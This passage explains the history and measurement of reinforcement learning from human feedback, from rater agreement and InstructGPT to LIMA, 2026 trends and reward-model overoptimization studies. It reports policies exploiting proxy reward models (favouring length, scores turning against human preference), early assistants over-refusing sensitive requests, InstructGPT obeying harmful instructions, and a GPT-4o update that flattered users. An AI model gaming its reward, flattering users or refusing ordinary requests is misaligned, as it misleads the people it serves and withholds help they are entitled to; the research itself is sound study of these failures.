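Disagreement among raters limits how accurate any reward model can be. Two raters agreed 72% of the time in the Reddit training data and about 67% of the time on news summaries. On the Reddit task, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The margins of error were about 2 and 4 points respectively, so the raters matched the researchers' judgments about as well as another researcher would have.

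A reward model can predict a rater's choice more often than two raters agree, but how much more often depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs of summaries. If every pair splits the raters in the same proportion, with a share p in the majority, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². At 72% agreement, p is 0.83, so a perfect model would be right 83% of the time. If raters are instead unanimous on 44% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, agreement is still 72%, but a perfect model would be right only 72% of the time. For any other pattern with the same agreement rate, a perfect model's accuracy would be between those two values.

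On news summaries, the same calculation puts the ceiling between 67% and 79%. The 6.7B reward model, trained only on Reddit, was 66.5% accurate on them. It may have been close to the ceiling or about 12 points below it, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell which. From the released data, Gooding and Mansoor show one pair on which 22 raters split 11 to 11 and another on which all 22 chose the same summary.

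They also tested which pairs are most useful for training. A reward model trained on the 2,000 most disputed pairs learned slowly and followed the experts' ratings less closely than ROUGE did. The most accurate reward model was trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels, and it beat the one trained only on the pairs with the highest agreement. Developers who try to maximize agreement may end up with easy pairs from which a reward model learns little.

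Some disagreement comes from overlooked errors. Two researchers agreed on only about 65% of the hardest pairs of summaries, but agreement rose to about 95% when researchers discussed pairs with each other. Some of that increase may be politeness, but discussion also lets one person point out an error that the other missed. Taking the most common choice of three raters raised agreement to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs.

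The ceiling applies to measured accuracy and does not directly limit the policy's quality. If raters make independent mistakes, these largely cancel, so a reward model with enough labels can still learn what most raters prefer. Mistakes that raters share remain in the labels. The raters of 2019 strongly agreed that copied sentences were better, and the model learned that preference.

### Whether judging is easier than writing

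The usual explanation for why comparisons work is that judging is easier than producing. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this idea to psychology, where recognizing something is easier than recalling it, and to computer science, where checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. It also lists exceptions. One study found no such gap when language models answered factual questions, and another described cases where models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

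The argument for RLHF has two parts. A person may be able to recognize a better summary than they could write, which would make comparisons a good use of their time. Learning to judge summaries may also be easier for a model than learning to write them, which would make a reward model worth training. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) investigated the second part in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

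Swamy and colleagues set out to explain why RLHF usually works better than DPO in practice. RLHF adds a reward model, but that model is trained only on the comparisons, so its scores can't contain any new information about what people want. They proved that both methods lead to the same policy if the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of preferences and training finds the best solution in each case.

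They reproduced the difference with the Reddit comparisons of 2020. They first trained a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model on the same data from the same starting point. Then they had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, used the reward model to pick the best and the worst, and ran DPO again on those pairs. This second round used no new human labels, yet it raised the win rate by 10 to 12 points over training only on the original comparisons. The gain stayed roughly the same when they used smaller fractions of the data. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the summaries in place of people.

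Their explanation is that a reward model is simpler to learn than a policy. In their example of a maze, the reward model only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction. If the reward can be learned from fewer examples, training a reward model first narrows the search to policies that would be best under some simple reward. DPO has to search among all policies, including many that are not the best under any simple reward.

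If this explanation is right, the second round should stop helping when judging summaries is no easier than writing them. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by cutting the summaries to two words, which leaves almost nothing to plan, and the advantage shrank to about one point. They then used a version of ROUGE as the true preference. Judging by ROUGE requires information about the reference summary, and a model with that information could write out the reference itself. In this test, the second round brought no improvement. In a separate check, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which is expected if judging summaries is fairly simple.

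These tests support the explanation, but each result could have another cause. No method can improve a two-word summary much, and GPT-4o supplied both the preferences and the final judgments for that test. In the ROUGE test, a model usually can't work out the reference's exact words from the post, so the reward model may have learned too little to be useful. Swamy and colleagues also partly ruled out several rival explanations, for example by adding new posts to the second round, which hardly helped. They claim only that they found less evidence against their own explanation than against the others.

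In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this reasoning. A policy trained with DPO can also judge answers, with β log(π/π₀) as an answer's reward. These implicit rewards usually predict people's choices less accurately than a separate reward model does. Swamy and colleagues also found this, and thought it was because a policy has to learn the harder task of writing. Razin and colleagues proved that it doesn't have to. A policy can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one without its probability of giving a correct answer growing by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the starting policy gives a correct answer once in a trillion tries, the trained one could rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still give a correct answer only about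 once in 45 million tries.

They confirmed this on the graph theory problem of finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. After they trained the policy on pairs of correct and incorrect routes, its implicit rewards picked the correct one in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. However, the policy produced no correct routes itself.

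Razin and colleagues instead attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to their dependence on exact wording. Raising the probability of one answer may not raise the probability of another with the same meaning, and can even lower it. A separate reward model uses the language model's internal representation of the whole answer, which is often similar for both. In their experiments, implicit rewards did worse than separate reward models when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, but as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

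This weakens one piece of evidence for the theory that judging is easier to learn. It doesn't explain why the second round's advantage nearly vanished for two-word summaries, but Razin and colleagues weren't trying to explain that. Neither paper tests whether people judge summaries better than they write them; both concern what a model can learn once the comparisons exist.

### The researchers' own standard

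Stiennon and colleagues tested their models more carefully than most. People judged the final summaries, the team estimated the effect of length, and other researchers could reuse the comparisons. But the team decided for itself that a good summary was one that conveyed the post faithfully to somebody who could read only the summary. The researchers taught raters this standard, monitored how well the raters followed it, and used the raters' judgments both to train the models and to test them.

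This makes the experiment a good test of whether RLHF can pass a standard from a few people, through 80 raters, to a model. It is a weaker test of whether the summaries are good, because the researchers never asked the people who wrote the posts, or ordinary Reddit readers, which summaries they preferred. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues warned that testing a model with the same group of people who trained it was "perilous", because the model might have learned their quirks. Closer supervision in 2020 reduced the risk from individual raters' quirks, but it could not protect against the researchers' own quirks.

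Using the researchers' labels as the standard may not matter much for summaries, since most people want roughly the same things from one. OpenAI recognized that it would matter more for tasks on which people disagree about the right behavior. It wrote that the researchers' labels should probably not be the standard for those tasks, and that people from the groups the technology affects should help define good behavior and work as raters.

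## InstructGPT and the chat assistants that followed

In the Reddit experiment, the researchers trained models for one task and could write down what they wanted. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same method to whatever customers asked a language model to do, from writing advertisements to explaining code. They called the resulting models InstructGPT. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way later that year.

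InstructGPT started from GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text. Customers sent prompts to GPT-3 from their own software through OpenAI's API, and the model often extended a request instead of carrying it out. In one example the researchers hand-picked, the prompt was a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT began the story.

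### Forty raters for many tasks

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. It chose people who did well on a screening test that measured how well they spotted sensitive text, how carefully they answered delicate prompts, and how often they ranked answers as the researchers did. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out an earlier InstructGPT model on OpenAI's website. For the first model, the contractors had to write prompts themselves, because people seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions.

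| Stage | Training prompts | Work by raters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | writing example answers |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | ranking four to nine answers per prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | none |

The rankings gave roughly ten pairs per prompt, so the reward model learned from several hundred thousand comparisons, while the one for Reddit summaries learned from about 65,000. The comparisons also covered a much wider range of tasks. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for new text, and only 4% asked for a summary.

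Training the largest model this way took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain it. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60.

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This is less surprising given that the smaller model was trained to follow instructions and GPT-3 was not. Raters preferred the 175B InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where an answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

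### How much the demonstrations contributed

The 85% figure reflects both imitation of the contractors' answers and reinforcement learning on their rankings. A comparison with the 175B supervised model, which had only the imitation training, comes closer to separating the two effects. InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time, give or take two points. This is strong evidence that training on the rankings improved the model beyond what the demonstrations had achieved, at least with 13,000 demonstrations of this quality.

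The 73.4% figure compares two finished models, so it doesn't quite measure one model before and after reinforcement learning. The supervised model in the test had gone through the demonstrations 16 times. Reinforcement learning started from a different model, which had gone through them only twice, with some ordinary pretraining text mixed in.

One can try to split the total gain over GPT-3 into two steps with the Bradley–Terry model. The 85% win rate over GPT-3 corresponds to a score gap of 1.73, and the 73.4% win rate over the supervised model corresponds to a gap of 1.02. The remaining 0.72 would come from the step from GPT-3 to the supervised model, so reinforcement learning would account for nearly 60% of the total gain.

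However, this arithmetic gives wrong answers where other results allow a check. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks. Those models won 29.8% and 26.8% of their comparisons with the supervised baseline. Adding up the gaps predicts that InstructGPT would beat them 87% and 88% of the time, but in direct comparisons it won 78% and 79%. The same arithmetic also puts GPT-3 with worked examples slightly above the supervised model, though raters placed it below. Gaps measured in separate steps evidently add up to more than the gap measured directly. If that holds for GPT-3 too, the step due to demonstrations was larger than 0.72, and the two kinds of training may have contributed about equally.

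The weak results of FLAN and T0 also show how much the choice of examples matters. Each model learned from about a million examples, but the supervised baseline beat both after training on 13,000. Public collections favor tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and answering factual questions, but these tasks made up only about 18% of what customers wanted.

### Losses on public benchmarks

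Reinforcement learning made the models worse at some tasks that customers rarely asked for. The scores below are for 175B models whose prompts included worked examples. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised | RL alone | RL with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
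| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. If making a model more helpful costs it other abilities, developers have a reason not to do it. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning, which adds a term to the objective:

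maximize: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ × average of log π(pretraining text)

The new term rewards the policy for still predicting the text that GPT-3 learned from. InstructGPT set the term's weight, γ, to 27.8 and used eight pretraining passages for every answer the policy generated. Raters liked the resulting models about as much as those trained without the extra text.

The researchers also tested a stronger KL penalty as a simpler remedy on the 1.3B model, with β up to 100 times its usual value. Scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. The recovery was probably incomplete because the penalty measures drift only in answers to customers' prompts. A policy can stay close to the original on those and still change on translation or reading tests.

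Adding pretraining text did not fully solve the problem. Without worked examples in the prompt, the 175B model trained this way scored 15.2 on DROP, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3. The supervised model scored 15.8, so imitation alone had already caused most of the decline.

### Who judged, and against what

The people who labeled the training data also did most of the evaluation, which Ziegler and colleagues had warned against in 2019. To see whether this mattered, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group, who had supplied no training labels and taken no screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. The researchers also split the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models were only about three percentage points less accurate at predicting the preferences of the group left out than those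 of the groups they were trained on.

The checks make it unlikely that the models had learned mainly the quirks of individual raters. They can't detect tastes the raters shared, like the 2019 raters' preference for copied sentences. Both groups came from the same two vendors, and of the 19 raters who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35 and 44% were Filipino or Bangladeshi. The checks also treat each recorded choice as the rater's stable preference, although later work questions how stable such choices are.

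Ouyang and colleagues used the reward model's scores to choose the baselines for InstructGPT, taking the highest-scoring candidates for the final supervised model, the worked examples in GPT-3's prompt, and the versions of FLAN and T0 that they tested. Insofar as the scores reflected what raters liked, this made the baselines stronger and InstructGPT's reported lead smaller. If the scores were wrong, the researchers might have passed over a candidate that raters would have preferred, which would have made the lead larger. That is probably the lesser risk, because they found that reward-model scores predicted people's preferences among supervised models better than the usual measure, the loss on held-out examples.

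A more serious weakness of the comparison with prompted GPT-3 is that little work went into the prompt. Two researchers spent an hour each on it and submitted their two best attempts. A longer search might well have reduced the 71%. The results were much the same on prompts written for GPT-3 as on the test prompts, which might have favored InstructGPT because people had written them for an earlier version of it.

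Raters had to guess what customers wanted. They marked the intent as unclear on 7.9% of the test prompts and were told to skip the most confusing ones, so the win rates leave out some of the requests a model is most likely to misunderstand.

The researchers also gave raters different priorities for training and testing. During training, raters were to put helpfulness first, but in the final tests they were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The win rates may therefore understate how well InstructGPT learned the preferences in its training data. Its behavior still reflected the training priorities. It usually obeyed harmful instructions, and when prompted to write maximally biased text, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

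Instructions to raters could have other unintended effects. The researchers had told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When InstructGPT was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome because many factors were unknown, including the ball's size, weight and density. The researchers suspected that the reward model had learned to score hedging highly in general.

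InstructGPT became the default on OpenAI's API in January 2022. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company trained the deployed versions on the same human feedback with a slightly different method, so customers did not use exactly the models in the experiment.

### Weekly feedback at Anthropic

Most comparisons in the InstructGPT experiment were between answers from supervised models, so the reward model was trained on few examples of the better answers that reinforcement learning would later produce. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by repeating the process of collecting comparisons and training on them. Working at Anthropic, another AI developer, they trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to hold conversations.

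Workers chatted with a model about anything they liked and chose between two replies at every turn. Nobody wrote demonstrations; instead, the starting model had learned to behave as if a fixed set of example conversations preceded each request. The researchers let the workers decide what counted as helpful, and checked the workers' writing but not their choices. Workers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of pairs, compared with 77% for the Reddit summaries. But the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, probably because many of the workers' mistakes canceled out in training.

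For about five weeks, the team trained new reward models and policies roughly once a week and had workers chat with the latest policies. This added 22,000 comparisons to the team's existing 96,000 on helpfulness. The final reward model's accuracy fell as the replies improved, from 74% on pairs from the starting model to 70% on pairs selected by best-of-n (usually with n = 16) and 67% on pairs from the weekly policies.

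Workers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds, but those policies also had more data and better training settings than the earlier ones, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison. They trained one policy on 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's replies and another on 44,000 comparisons drawn equally from the starting model, best-of-n and the weekly policies, keeping all other settings identical. Workers preferred the second policy.

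This shows that comparisons of better replies are more useful than the same number of comparisons of ordinary ones. It doesn't show that weekly updates are necessary, because a third of the second policy's data came from best-of-n, which doesn't require retraining the policy. The workers also changed over the project, and Bai and colleagues thought the workers' quality had probably improved, which would make the later labels better regardless of the model.

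The experiment also revealed a problem with how the team collected data on harm. Workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the *more* harmful of each pair, so their conversations became increasingly harmful. The data showed the model what to avoid but contained few thoughtful replies to dangerous requests, so the model could easily score well by refusing. Some early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Training on more helpfulness prompts partly corrected this.

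Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that RLHF made small models worse on public benchmarks. When prompts contained no worked examples, however, it improved the two largest models on every standard language test except one. Their scores rose on HellaSwag, where OpenAI's 175B model had lost nearly four points when trained without added pretraining text. Anthropic's team also added no pretraining text and used a very weak KL penalty, so neither can explain the difference. The two groups used different pretrained models and different prompts. Evidently, RLHF does not always cause an alignment tax.

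Bai and colleagues also paid professional writers to compose good conversations, and workers preferred the model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. This result bears on whether RLHF can beat careful human writing, which the Reddit experiment left open. But the team warned against applying the figure to real tasks, and they did not train a model to imitate the writers.

### ChatGPT

In its post introducing ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slightly different data. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT data, rewritten as dialogue. For the reward model, trainers talked to the chatbot and ranked alternative versions of its messages. OpenAI then optimized the policy with PPO, and repeated the process several times.

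In the post, OpenAI traced several faults to this training. ChatGPT was too wordy, partly because trainers had preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. It also sometimes stated falsehoods convincingly, and OpenAI explained that reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Demonstrations could make this worse, because the right answer depends on what the model has learned, but trainers write from their own knowledge. A model trained to imitate statements of facts it never learned may become prone to making facts up.

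ChatGPT made RLHF famous, but its success is poor evidence of how much RLHF contributed. OpenAI did not publish win rates, the number of labels, or a comparison with a version trained only with supervised learning. ChatGPT also had a newer pretrained model than InstructGPT, and anyone could use it for free in a chat window. The evidence that RLHF made assistants better still comes from experiments like InstructGPT, which compared models trained from the same starting point.

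### Whether a thousand examples are enough

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, argued that most of this effort was unnecessary. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned Meta's 65B-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

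On 300 prompts, crowd workers judged LIMA's answers equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. The figures were 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. These figures include ties, so they are higher than LIMA's win rates. Workers preferred GPT-4's answer in 57% of comparisons and Claude's in 54%.

LIMA shows that a strong pretrained model can become a decent assistant after fine-tuning on very few demonstrations. It is much weaker evidence against RLHF, because the models it was compared with had different pretrained models, and LIMA may have beaten DaVinci003 because LLaMA was a better starting point. A direct test would have trained LLaMA further with RLHF and compared the two versions. OpenAI had run that kind of test with GPT-3, and its supervised model lost to the RLHF version 73.4% of the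 time, despite having 13 times as many demonstrations as LIMA.

LIMA also relied on human preferences. Of its 1,000 examples, 400 came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites whose users vote on answers. Zhou and colleagues took the top answer to highly rated questions and discarded any shorter than 1,200 characters. Another 150 examples came from the most upvoted posts in a Reddit writing forum. In effect, they used best-of-n sampling with people as both writers and judges. In a test on a smaller model, removing the quality and style filters from the Stack Exchange answers lowered the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

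Imitation on this scale also did not make LIMA reliably safe. The training set had 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests, and LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. It was more likely to fail when the bad intention was only implied.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the claim on tasks with correct answers. They fine-tuned one copy of an 8B Llama 3 model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The first model solved 14.7% of new problems and the second 46.5%. But when GPT-4o had to choose the better answer using LIMA's own judging instructions, it chose the first model's 84.4% of the time, because of their chatty style, and the second model's 0.24%.

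Formatting errors nearly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the researchers added thousands more. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) similarly finds that much of the effect of alignment lies in a narrow set of stylistic words, while reasoning looks less superficial. These results refute the idea that a thousand general examples are enough for everything. They don't show that comparisons are needed, because the extra training in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment was also imitation.

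Part of the dispute comes from the vagueness of words like "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a quantity:

C(task at level δ | model) = length of the shortest program that, using the model, scores at least δ on the task

The program can contain training examples, changes to the model's parameters or a prompt, so the definition puts all three ways of adapting a model on one scale. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit. The researchers found that programs of 151 kilobytes or less, about the size of one photograph, could bring some models to strong performance on some tasks, which supports the hypothesis. But a model fresh from pretraining often needed megabytes or even gigabytes to reach its best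 performance. After post-training, a program at least thousands of times shorter could reach the same level. Post-training had made it easy to reach an ability that pretraining had made possible. The measure ignores the work of finding the short program, which is much of what a developer pays for.

An observation by Bai and colleagues suggests that RLHF, too, mostly makes existing behavior more common. For much of training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The reweighting formula for the best policy gives the same pattern. When β is large, the average reward rises by about v/β and the divergence is about v/(2β²), where v is the variance of the rewards under the starting policy. Eliminating β gives

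gain in reward ≈ √(2v × KL)

In the earlier example with three possible answers, v is 0.61. At a divergence of 0.08 nats, the formula gives a gain of about 0.3, close to the actual 0.33. Bai and colleagues conjectured that when training follows this line, it might only be concentrating the policy on behavior the policy already had, and that new skills might show up as a departure from the line. The pattern alone can't prove this conjecture.

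### Human preferences in late 2026

By December 2026, RLHF was one of three main methods for training a model after pretraining, along with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (Lambert, 2026, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*). The last of these has grown fastest. It provides the source of truth that OpenAI said ChatGPT's training lacked, but only for tasks that software can check.

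The use of reinforcement learning has grown greatly. Lambert shows figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis in which pretraining's share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing fell from 67% to 7% between early 2024 and late 2026, while post-training's share rose from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates. Reinforcement learning took about 5% as many processor-hours as pretraining for DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, and more than 1.7 times as many for Beam, which Reflection AI released in October 2026.

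Little of this growth should be attributed to human preferences. Lambert describes large training runs in which models practice in about a million software environments, and much of the cost is the computing needed to generate their attempts. The figures don't separate preference training from the rest. Preference training can still have a large effect with a small share of the computing. For InstructGPT, reinforcement learning on human rankings used less than 2% as much computing as pretraining, and raters preferred the result to the supervised model nearly three times out of four.

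Preferences remain useful where no program can check an answer, as with advice, explanations or tone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as a process in which the preference data, reward models and safety policies all keep changing, much as they did in Anthropic's weekly rounds.

Models provide a growing share of the feedback, partly because human feedback is expensive. In the typical process that Lambert describes, a reward model or an LLM judge scores new answers in each round. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) wanted to train in repeated rounds but considered fresh human feedback too expensive for most open-source projects, so they trained a preference model on public datasets and used it in place of raters. A model's choices may pass on its biases, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns, and GPT-4o's preference for chatty wrong answers shows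 how large such a bias can be.

People can also direct this feedback by writing principles for how a model should behave. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model then judges answers against those principles. Claude already learned from such feedback when Zhou and colleagues compared it with LIMA in April 2023. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the long-term aim as alignment that models carry out entirely on their own. People would still choose the principles, but principles about being honest or kind are less specific than a choice between two particular answers, so the judging model has to decide how to apply them.

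It has also become harder to tell what human preferences contribute to a finished model. Several developers now train separate specialist models, each with its own supervised and reinforcement learning, and then train a single model to match them all. Lambert names Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash as the first to use this method and DeepSeek V4 among those that followed. Human preferences may shape one specialist heavily and another not at all. An experiment like InstructGPT's, with one model trained on human comparisons and one without, would reveal little about such a system unless the developer repeated it for each specialist. Developers still have reason to measure the effect, as OpenAI learned in April 2025 when it had to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

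## Overoptimization measured with a model in place of raters, 2022

During reinforcement learning, the reward model's average score almost always rises, because the algorithm is designed to raise it. People may not like the results any better, because the policy may be moving toward answers that the reward model scores too high. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured how far a policy can be optimized before its real quality starts to fall. They made this affordable by replacing the human raters with another reward model.

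### Summaries that people liked less as the score rose

The Reddit experiment of 2020 had already shown overoptimization with human raters. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, with KL penalties from strong to weak, and asked raters to compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. Raters liked the summaries more after light optimization but less after heavier optimization, although the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually the model's scores were anticorrelated with human preferences.

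Another of their tests suggests how this can happen. Raters made small edits that improved summaries, and the 6.7B reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edit also made the summary shorter, the figures fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. A bias toward length barely lowers a reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs, but a policy can exploit it in every summary it writes.

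Tracing the rise and fall precisely would take many labels, because researchers would have to measure small differences in preference at many levels of optimization for each reward model.

### The gold reward model

Gao and colleagues took the 6B reward model from the InstructGPT experiment, called it the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers from a 1.2B policy, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

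One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a 12M proxy picked a sponge. From 100, it picked a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a much lower gold score. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Most people would presumably choose the sponge, so the gold model is also an imperfect guide to what people want.

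### Two curves

Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores followed smooth curves. Gao and colleagues plotted them against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization holds it back. Both numbers depend on the optimization method and the proxy. (This β has nothing to do with the KL penalty, which was zero in most of these experiments.)

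For example, best-of-n with n = 16 has a KL divergence of log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats, so d is about 1.355. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only to make the arithmetic easy, the gold score is 1.355 × (1 − 0.25 × 1.355), or about 0.90.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
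| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Because α is 1, the column for d also gives the score the policy would reach if β were zero. Drawing 147 answers instead of 16 improves the result only slightly, and drawing more than 147 makes it worse. In general, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

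The best-of-n curve passed a demanding test. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. They had no such advance prediction for reinforcement learning, although a curve fitted to the early part of training extrapolated fairly well to the rest. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold at the very start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

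The curves can't show whether best-of-n or reinforcement learning is better at a given KL divergence, because the two methods move away from the starting policy so differently. Best-of-n stays close to it, and its divergence grows roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning each step builds on the last, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so improvement and overoptimization both happen at much larger divergences. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

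### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose each proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both follow a normal distribution, and both average zero. Then among answers with a given proxy score,

expected gold score = proxy score × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the gold scores and N is the variance of the noise. If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score. Noise of this kind makes the proxy too optimistic, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average.

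The gold score falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the answers in the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will write answers far longer than any that the gold model preferred. They had seen policies do this in other experiments. They attribute most of the β term to errors of this kind, and the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score to noise.

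On this view, fresh labels should help, because they cover the answers the policy has started to write. Gao and colleagues worked out how much. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model and the same α and β, each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Summing over the rounds gives

gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so the rounds add βd log k to what a single round would achieve. The researchers did not test this, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. It does fit with earlier experience, since both the Pong policies of 2017 and Anthropic's assistants of 2022 benefited from labels on newer behavior.

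### Larger reward models, more data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies withstood more optimization. For reinforcement learning, α barely changed with proxy size and β fell steadily as proxy size increased, so larger proxies led to higher peaks. The trend was regular enough to predict the peak for other sizes.

More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, the proxies predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 labels gave a loss of 0.684, compared with 0.693 for guessing and 0.655 for training on 8,000 different labels. The threshold probably depends on the task, since Gooding and Mansoor trained a useful reward model on 2,000 human comparisons of summaries. Gao and colleagues did not find a law for data as regular as the one for size, though in 2026 Google DeepMind fitted one relating gain to the number of comparisons.

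A larger policy did not overoptimize sooner. A 6B policy started with better answers than the 1.2B policy and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The researchers tried only these two sizes.

Stiennon and colleagues had used a KL penalty partly to keep the policy's answers in the region where the reward model is reliable. In the 2022 experiment, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but left the gold score unchanged. Training with the penalty gave the same gold score as training without it and stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings.

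These results measure the gap between a proxy and the model that labeled its data, but not the gap between labels and what people want, which arises when a rater chooses an answer that only looks right. The gold model also never contradicted itself, and Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment gives reason to ask what else simulated raters leave out. The proxies and the gold model were all versions of GPT-3, so they may have shared errors that the experiment could not detect. The values of α and β are therefore a poor guide to training with people, but Stiennon and colleagues also saw a rise and fall with real raters.

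### Several reward models at once

If separately trained reward models make different mistakes, a policy should be less able to exploit all of them at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with a similar setup, using openly available models and a 7B gold reward model. They also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. The researchers combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

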